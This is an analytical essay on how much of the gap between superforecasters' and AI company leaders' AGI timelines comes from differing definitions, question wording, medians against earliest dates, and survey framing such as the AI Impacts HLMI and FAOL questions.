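# How much of the gap between superforecasters' and AI insiders' AGI forecasts comes from definitions and question wording

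## The gap and the ways wording could produce it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any kind of intellectual work about as well as people can. Earlier systems handled one task, such as chess or translation. Nobody has settled how well an AGI must perform or which work counts. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has described AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Other companies and researchers set different standards.

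Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades from group to group. The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect it within a few years, and OpenAI's president believes it is already here. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, have tended to give dates around the middle of the century or later. Some of that gap may be real disagreement about the future, and some may exist only because the two groups have been forecasting different things.

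### Superforecasters, insiders and experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for questions that would soon be answered, mostly about politics and economics. The people who did best over many questions earned the title. Their authority rests on their scored record on these short-run questions. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, cautions in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and unprecedented ones.

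Insiders are the leaders and employees of companies building the most advanced AI. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else. They also need to raise money, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join such a company. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic.

A much larger pool of experts, including academics, economists and policy researchers, stands between superforecasters and AI insiders. News reports often treat experts and insiders as one group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, had 277 experts in its second round. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 of them, about a fifth, were industry professionals, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report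 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Agreement between superforecasters and experts would therefore not show that superforecasters agree with insiders.

### Median forecasts and resolution criteria

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years rather than choosing a single date. The forecaster's median is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are sorted by year.

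The most quoted superforecaster dates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Quoting only the median leaves out the 5% chance they gave to such a system existing by 2035.

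Resolution criteria are the written rules for judging whether a forecast event has happened. Some can be applied almost mechanically, as in another XPT question, which asked what year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with published scores. Others depend on a person's judgment, as in the XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Remarks to journalists usually come with no criteria. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

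### The headline contrast

The table lists company leaders' recent statements alongside the XPT medians. The remarks by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, are from *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both spoke of "two to three years", shown in the last column as calendar years.

| Who | When | What would arrive | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 |
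| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems generally smarter than humans | Already here |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | One system that passes four set tests | Median 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | One system that passes the same four tests | Median 2060 |
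| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |

On these figures, the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the superforecasters' is about thirty years, but two features of the table make that number less reliable.

The leaders' dates are not medians. "Two to three years" could be a best guess, or the date if everything goes well. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) gives a conditional forecast, that "Powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power, hold for another year or two. 80,000 Hours lists company leaders as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, presumably inferred from remarks about two to five years, and marks their definition as unclear. The leaders' dates have been fairly steady, so much of the apparent shortening of their timelines is just time passing. Amodei's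 remark of January 2025 and his essay of June 2026 point to roughly the same calendar years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Hassabis was saying three to five years in 2025, which meant 2028 to 2030, though Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures.

The superforecasters made their predictions before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. XPT participants stopped updating theirs on 31 October, and a second set, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from the company Good Judgment Inc., also predates the release. Opinion has since shifted a long way toward earlier dates. In a large survey of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the forecast in 2020 was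 that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, even though it had moved two years later over the previous twelve months.

Superforecasters also seem to have moved their AGI forecasts earlier. When LEAP asked them again in April and May 2026, their median was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But LEAP defined AGI differently from the XPT, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 may reflect the new definition as well as a change of mind, and we can't tell from the two forecasts alone how much each contributed.

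### Different beliefs, different questions, different readings

The simplest explanation of the gap is that the groups picture the same machine but disagree about how soon anyone will build it. Hastings-Woodhouse collects the arguments on each side as they stood in 2025. People who expected AGI soon pointed to the length of the software tasks that AI could finish, which was doubling about every seven months, and to the chance that AI would take over AI research and speed up everything else. People who expected it later replied that benchmarks measure whatever is easy to score, that real jobs depend on context that is hard to give a machine, and that automated researchers would still have to wait for chips and experiments. One XPT team attributed its internal split to differences in method. Some members projected from the last year or two of progress, while others gave more weight to some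 75 years of AI research and the optimistic predictions that had failed during that time.

Four XPT questions provide direct evidence that beliefs differ even when wording isn't the cause. They were about AI results on three standard benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, and everyone read the same text, which left little to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. For Olympiad gold by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups were too cautious about AI, superforecasters more so. However, these experts were not insiders, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects from hydrogen prices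 to bioweapons.

Alternatively, the groups may have answered different questions. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which a system trained on what people knew up to 1911 must derive general relativity by itself. The XPT's advanced AI had to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by conversation. It also had to answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. One person could give very different dates for these two systems without contradiction. Such differences are easy to miss. For example, 80,000 Hours says the XPT superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus, which includes robotic manipulation, but the question text that Hadshar reproduces includes the Atari game and no robotics.

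People can read the same definition and still forecast different events. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with an exceptional record, defined AGI as a system able to pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. The organisers conceded that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously capable and valuable, and they told the forecasters to take the definition "in spirit" and not "as is". Someone who forecast the literal test should have given a later date than someone who followed that advice, even if the two agreed about everything AI would be able to do.

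Most published comparisons do not separate these explanations. Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Samotsvety's members had engaged far more deeply with AI, which may explain the difference. But the two forecasts also used different thresholds and different instructions for interpreting them, and ChatGPT came out between the two.

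### Dividing the gap into two parts

A little arithmetic keeps these things apart. It uses three dates:

- *S(own)*: the superforecasters' median on the threshold they were actually given.
- *S(insider)*: the superforecasters' median on the threshold the insiders have in mind.
- *I(insider)*: the insiders' median on that same insider threshold.

The observed gap is *S(own)* − *I(insider)*. Subtracting *S(insider)* and adding it back changes nothing, so:

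*S(own)* − *I(insider)* = [*S(own)* − *S(insider)*] + [*S(insider)* − *I(insider)*]

The first bracket is the definition effect, which is how far the superforecasters' date moves when only the threshold changes. The second is the same-question gap, which is how far apart the two groups remain when both answer the insiders' question. The equation is true whatever the numbers are, but it shows that the sizes of both brackets depend on *S(insider)*, a date that isn't in the headline table.

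If *S(own)* is 2060 and *I(insider)* is 2028, the gap is 32 years, and a few invented values for the missing date show how it could divide. If superforecasters given the insiders' threshold would say 2040, the definition effect is 20 years and the same-question gap is 12, so wording accounts for most of the gap. If they would say 2055, wording accounts for 5 years and 27 remain. They might also say 2070, because rediscovering general relativity could well be harder than chatting convincingly and learning an Atari game. The definition effect would then be *minus* 10 years and the same-question gap 42, so the difference in wording would have made the disagreement look smaller than it is.

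The dispute is therefore mainly verbal only if the definition effect is positive and accounts for close to the whole gap. The superforecasters' threshold would have to be much harder to meet than the insiders', not just different. To explain even half of a 32-year gap, a change of wording alone would have to bring the superforecasters' median forward by 16 years.

To measure the definition effect, researchers can give both wordings to one group of superforecasters, or one wording to each random half of a group, at about the same time. To measure the same-question gap, they can give the insiders' wording to both superforecasters and insiders, again at about the same time. If the forecasts have different dates, as they do in the table, the gap also reflects whatever the superforecasters learned in between, and a careless comparison will attribute that effect to wording or to belief. Moving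 the insiders onto the superforecasters' threshold instead could divide the same gap differently.

Forecasters can read the same question differently, which complicates both measurements. If insiders interpret a phrase like "almost all tasks" loosely and superforecasters interpret it strictly, the resulting difference becomes part of the same-question gap and looks just like a difference of belief. Tight resolution criteria reduce the problem, as does having forecasters explain in writing what they took the question to mean.

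The same-question gap is much harder to measure than the other term. Insiders are a minority on expert panels, and the category "industry professional" includes many people who have never worked at a company building frontier AI. The heads of those companies have seldom given a threshold for AGI exact enough for superforecasters to forecast the same thing. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

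## What company leaders and staff mean when they give a date

In the sum above, *I(insider)* is the insiders' median forecast for their own threshold. Company leaders rarely state either the median or the threshold clearly. They tend to give a definition in one document and a date in an interview months later, where they use different words.

### OpenAI's three definitions

The standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. It is a test of ability, so a system could pass it in a laboratory before any employer had bought it, and "most" allows the system to fail at a large minority of work. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the work includes plumbing and nursing, which humans the system has to beat, or what it may cost to run. Accounting would therefore count as work the system does better even if running it cost ten times an accountant's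 salary.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the only hint about which tasks matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans this refers to, what the systems would be smarter at, and using what tools.

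OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a much stricter test. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a firmer definition than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through its versions. According to documents The Information obtained in 2024, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit figure as an addition to wording close to the charter's.

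A profit test excludes systems that cost more to run than they earn. It also nearly requires wide use, although a system could be *able* to generate $100 billion before it has earned that much. OpenAI did not then expect to make an annual profit until 2029. A forecaster who could have said 2027 under the charter would therefore have had reason to choose a year in the 2030s under the contract. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison interprets the April change as the end of the clause, so the profit test probably doesn't affect the dates OpenAI's leaders give now.

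The dates company leaders give are hard to tie to any one definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models able to do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he said the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had already arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A month later he told TIME that OpenAI would declare by December 2026 that it had achieved AGI internally (reported in Latent Space, 2026, *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026*). AI that surpasses people would normally come after AI that equals them, so Altman can't have been using both "singularity" and "AGI" in their usual senses. The December date is also a forecast of his own company's announcement, which he has some power to bring about.

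### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei of Anthropic mostly writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats a definition he first gave in 2024. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Scale is also part of the definition, and Amodei expects that by about 2027 the largest groups of linked chips will be able to run millions of copies at superhuman speed (Fortune, 2026). He doesn't require that businesses adopt the system or that it undercut human wages.

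This threshold differs from the one in his January 2025 Davos remark about AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". A system could meet the Davos threshold and still be a worse biologist than the best biologists. But "almost all tasks", taken literally, includes manual ones, which powerful AI could do only by directing machines that somebody else had built.

Amodei hedges his dates, but people who summarize them tend to leave the hedges out. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", but also that it could be considerably further out. In the same essay he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears in about 2027. That year is a premise in a thought experiment, though it could easily be misquoted as a prediction.

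### Two thresholds at Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. This is far more demanding than OpenAI's "most", because a system that lacks even one ability fails. In April 2026 he named several abilities that current systems lacked, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The systems did not keep learning from experience as people do, they lost track of long tasks, and they could solve a hard mathematical problem and then fail at elementary logic. His Einstein Test requires a system to match an exceptional scientist. His definition does not include manual work, adoption or cost.

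Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, uses a less demanding definition. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can also match the achievements of exceptional people, such as new theories in physics. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Company leaders rarely give a median in this strict sense.

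Hassabis's dates have moved more than Amodei's. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was saying 2030, possibly sooner. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, give or take one. By October his estimate was 2028 or 2029.

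### Leaders who say AGI is here, or that the word is useless

Greg Brockman told reporters that people might eventually look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His claim was looser than some headlines suggested. A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

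Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts AGI's arrival years earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, which Agüera y Arcas considers enough for AGI. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis, who also works for Google, differ by five years or more on when AGI arrives, but they may agree about what existing models can do.

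Altman has taken several positions on AGI. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually, not literally, and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (techyes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). By September 2026 he was calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age reported. The principles he issued for OpenAI in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The company also sets itself narrower goals, such as an "AI research intern", which Altman said in a speech it had achieved (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

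The table puts each date beside the definition that fits it best. "Wide use" means that people must actually have adopted the system.

| Speaker or document | Latest date | Threshold | Physical work? | Wide use? | Human level | Cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Declared by December 2026 (said August 2026) | Unclear; the charter asks for better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated | No | Better than humans, unspecified | No |
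| Brockman, OpenAI | About now (September 2026) | Unclear; OpenAI also says "generally smarter than humans" | Not stated | No | Better than humans, unspecified | No |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract | None; clause apparently ended April 2026 | Charter-style wording, plus ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not stated | Nearly | Better than humans, unspecified | Yes, through profit |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 2027–2028, if scaling continues (June 2026) | "Powerful AI" | Only through machines it controls | No | Above Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | No |
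| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2028–2029 (October 2026) | All human cognitive abilities | No | No | Up to the most exceptional people | No |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | 50% by 2028 (December 2025) | "Minimal AGI" | No | No | Typical person | No |
| Agüera y Arcas, Google | Already here, with language models (September 2026) | Open-ended generality | No | No | No minimum | No |

Among Amodei, Hassabis and Legg, the harder thresholds don't have later dates, as they should if definitions were driving the dates. Legg gives 2028 for AI with only the abilities of a typical person, and Amodei gives much the same date for AI that surpasses a Nobel Prize winner. Perhaps insiders expect AI to pass quickly from typical to exceptional ability, so the exact threshold hardly matters to them. Or they may have a general sense that something very large will happen in the late 2020s and attach whichever definition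 is available. Three people are too few to decide between these explanations.

### One forecast, several years

Even when people agree on what counts as AGI, "AGI in two years" is ambiguous. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note, guesses that most people who give such timelines mean the median. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely year, and that it tends to be earlier than the median. A speaker may also mean the earliest year that seems realistic.

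A made-up forecast shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody gives AGI the following chances of arriving:

- 10% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031
- 3% in each year from 2032 to 2040, which adds 27%
- 1% in each year from 2041 to 2050, which adds 10%
- 11% that it never arrives

The forecaster could truthfully say that AGI "could come as early as 2027", since that year has a one-in-ten chance. The most likely year is 2028. The median is 2031, because the cumulative chance is 46% by the end of 2030 and 52% by the end of 2031. The average is undefined when there is any chance of "never", but leaving those cases out gives an average of about 2033.

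The gap between the most likely year and the median depends on how the forecast spreads probability over later years. If the chances for 2027 to 2029 stay the same, totaling 38%, and each year from 2030 gets 1% until the rest is used up, the most likely year is still 2028 but the median is 2041. Some real forecasts have much longer tails. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 10% chance of artificial superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195 or never.

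So an insider who says "2028" could have a median in the 2040s, much closer to the superforecasters'. Hassabis's other remarks rule this out in his case. If he thought in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, his median was no later than 2031, and probably a few years earlier. That remark also fits fairly well with what he said in May and June, so some of the apparent movement in his dates may come from describing different parts of one forecast. But some of it reflects a real change, because he told *The Wall Street Journal* "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as Kanchwala reports. According to 24matins, he has also acknowledged using a more urgent tone to make governments, economists and the public take the prospect seriously, which is a reason not to read too much into each change.

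Amodei's median is harder to determine. "As little as" one to two years gives only the earliest date in his forecast. His June 2026 statement is firmer, but it is conditional on scaling continuing for long enough, and he hasn't published how likely he thinks that is or how likely powerful AI would be if it did. If he gave continued scaling a 70% chance, and powerful AI an 80% chance in that case, the combined probability would be 56%, and his median would fall within the period. If he gave continued scaling only a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 40%, and his median would be later unless the remaining cases added another 10 points.

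OpenAI's charter contains a better model for such statements because it gives both a probability and a deadline, leaving only the definition of AGI open to dispute. The company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

### Polls of people close to the companies

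Leaders' remarks are poor evidence of what their employees expect. Two informal polls have reached people who follow the companies closely, but neither was a survey of frontier-lab staff, and the respondents are best described as outsiders.

The first poll covered METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. Jurkovic, then an intern there, polled the staff and reported that more than half had a median forecast for AGI before the end of 2030. AGI in this poll meant AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. Jurkovic's best guess for the true share of staff with such a median was around 80%, but Jurkovic described the method as not "super robust" and gave no fuller breakdown of the answers. One person replied that people disagree about how much remote workers contribute. Somebody who thinks many remote jobs are nearly worthless will expect AI to automate them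 sooner, whatever they believe about AI.

The second, from February 2026, was more detailed. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". This definition is stricter on cost than any of the company leaders' own. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 2033. The middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Several respondents said that including physical jobs made their dates later.

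The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would have a 25% chance of arriving. The median answer, from only 48 people, was 2030, about three years earlier than the group's date for a 50% chance. In this group, mistaking an early possibility for a median forecast would therefore produce an error of a few years rather than decades.

Neither sample is neutral, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on its dangers, and the Summit's organisers chose whom to invite. The results also can't show whether METR's staff expect faster progress than the Summit's attendees did, because a threshold limited to remote jobs is easier to reach than one covering most of the economy.

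### Money and inside knowledge

Critics suspect that company leaders give early dates because early dates attract investment. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism pointed out that this suited a company that needed ever more money and computing power. The Microsoft contract gave OpenAI's leaders another motive while it lasted, because reaching AGI would have freed the company's technology from Microsoft's claims. These are good reasons to discount a leader's date somewhat, but we can't tell from them how large the discount should be.

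Insiders' access to unreleased systems, the usual explanation, can justify a different view of what AI will do next year, but it explains only a little of a thirty-year difference over AGI, because it puts them ahead by weeks or months. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the unreleased Astra met the company's goal of an automated research intern by September, a target that Latent Space had been following for nine months. Outsiders could not check this until the release began on 3 September. OpenAI was judging its own result, but it had named a milestone and a month in advance, which most AGI forecasters don't do.

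## Tasks, whole jobs and economic effects

Most of the company leaders' thresholds for AGI describe what a system can do, not whether anyone has bought it. Other thresholds depend on price, adoption or economic growth. A forecaster with a single view of how AI will develop could therefore give different AGI dates for different thresholds.

### Six dates from one history

Marlow is an imaginary system that can do any computer-based job as well as a competent employee can. The table gives its history, and the last column lists real thresholds that fall at about the same point.

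| Arrival point | What happens | Date | Similar real threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists inside a company | Marlow passes its developer's private tests | March 2029 | Altman's forecast that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally |
| Publicly known | The developer announces Marlow and publishes the results | October 2029 | Metaculus's question about a system "devised, tested, and publicly announced" |
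| On sale | Customers can hire Marlow for $300 per hour of human work replaced | June 2030 | LEAP's condition on availability |
| Costs no more than a worker | The price falls to $50, the hourly cost of an employee | Early 2033 | "More cheaply than human workers", in the AI Impacts surveys |
| Widely used | Half of all firms with suitable work use Marlow | 2038 | The OpenAI–Microsoft profit test, roughly |
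| Shows in output statistics | Economists can see Marlow's effect in national growth figures | 2042 | Transformative AI, defined by growth in world output |

The date in the fourth row depends entirely on the price. If the price halves every year, it falls from $300 to $50 in log₂(300/50) ≈ 2.6 years, which gives early 2033. If it halves every two years, the fall takes 5.2 years and the date moves to 2035, although Marlow's abilities are the same in both cases.

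The statistics lag because even a widely used system can have a modest effect on growth at first. Suppose that by 2038 Marlow does a tenth of all paid work at half the cost. That saves 5% of the wage bill, or 3% of output if wages make up 60% of output. Spread over five years of adoption, the saving adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

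The order of the six points can change. A developer might charge less than human wages from the first day of sales, or keep its system secret and use it to run its own businesses, affecting output before outsiders know the system exists. A question can also set its threshold earlier than all six points. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers, told respondents to treat a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Marlow meets that standard in 2028, when it has not yet been built.

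The first and last rows are 13 years apart, so two people could agree about everything that will happen to Marlow while one says 2029 and the other says 2042. This kind of lag probably doesn't explain the 32-year gap between Hassabis and the XPT superforecasters, even though 13 years would be a large part of it. The XPT's "advanced AI" only had to pass four tests, and the definition didn't require anyone to buy it.

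### Two questions for one population

AI Impacts has run the largest experiment on how question wording changes AGI forecasts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, with a response rate of 15%. It randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions about machines that outperform people at everything.

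One group answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

The other group answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when this is true of every occupation. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four jobs would become automatable (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an existing job they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave dates for that too.

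Each person gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI, based on 1,714 usable answers, and 2116 for FAOL, based on 774. Earlier editions of the survey also gave a later year for FAOL than for HLMI.

| Edition | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
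|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The definitions rule out adoption time, the time employers would need to replace their staff, as an explanation for the 69 years. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the FAOL definition covers only whether machines "could be built" for every job, so a respondent who followed the instructions had no reason to add time for adoption. Both definitions also set the same cost condition and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. In Marlow's history, the two questions concern the same point.

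Some respondents may not have followed the instructions. The FAOL question includes the instruction about feasibility in its definition of a single automatable occupation, so people may have read it several questions before they gave a date for all occupations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group's summary page, omits the instruction when it quotes the FAOL definition, which could mislead readers too.

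The averages also hide a good deal. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. Half of the respondents had given years for set probabilities, and the other half had given probabilities for set years. These are the middle answers in each group:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
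| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Curve-fitting therefore doesn't explain the gap. But the year 2116 poorly describes what a typical researcher thinks. When Adamczewski plotted the chances researchers gave FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. Averaging the two clusters gives a curve that reaches 50% at a date few people in either would choose. With the original averaging method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

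### Why the jobs question produced later dates

If machines can do every task, they can do every task in any job, such as a surgeon's. HLMI should therefore imply FAOL, so the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. The researchers instead gave FAOL a much lower chance than HLMI.

Adamczewski concludes that the two questions are different framings of one question and should in principle get the same answer. He pools them with equal weight and also changes the method of averaging. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2016 survey, more cautiously called the questions "logically similar".

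Automating every task may not be fully equivalent to automating every job, partly because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. An employee also has to decide which tasks need doing, notice when a plan has gone wrong and keep a project on course for months. Someone who thinks of a "task" as a short, well-specified piece of work, like fine-tuning a model or folding laundry, could expect machines to do every task and still fail at the job.

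The answers about AI research fit this explanation. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper in about 19 years. They expected HLMI in 24 years and automation of the occupation "AI researcher" later still. In 2016, respondents expected HLMI in 45 years and automation of that occupation in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Respondents evidently thought that an AI researcher's job involves much more than producing papers. Still, "every task", read literally, includes deciding what to study and supervising a project, so the answers remain inconsistent even though the explanation makes them easier to understand.

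The questions about particular jobs probably pushed FAOL dates later as well. Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents had already given dates for AI research and for a job they had picked as hard to automate. Their date for *all* jobs couldn't sensibly be earlier than either of those dates. The HLMI group hadn't first gone through a similar list of difficult tasks.

Considering jobs separately can greatly change a forecast that requires all of them to be automatable. Suppose there were only ten kinds of job, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2047. The chance that all ten would be automatable by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For that chance to be 50%, each job would need a chance of about 93%. Real jobs aren't independent, since one advance in AI could make many of them automatable together, so the true effect is smaller. But a person who imagines a generally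 capable machine and estimates when it will arrive may never consider the job that is hardest to automate.

There is slight evidence that the HLMI group neglected hard cases. In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that researchers thought solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. That is three years later than the HLMI forecast, even though HLMI includes every task. Different people answered the two questions and the three-year difference could be noise, but neglecting hard cases would produce a difference in this direction.

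Priming can't fully explain why respondents dated FAOL later than HLMI, because their answers about single jobs were already inconsistent with their HLMI answers. Before they had to consider all occupations at once, they expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to be automated later than HLMI, and those of truck driver and retail salesperson earlier. Respondents seem to have treated difficult professions as harder than "every task", and then given FAOL a later date than the hardest of them. AI Impacts could separate the two influences by asking some people about FAOL without the preceding questions, or by asking others to date the hardest task they can think of before they answer about HLMI. The 2023 survey did neither.

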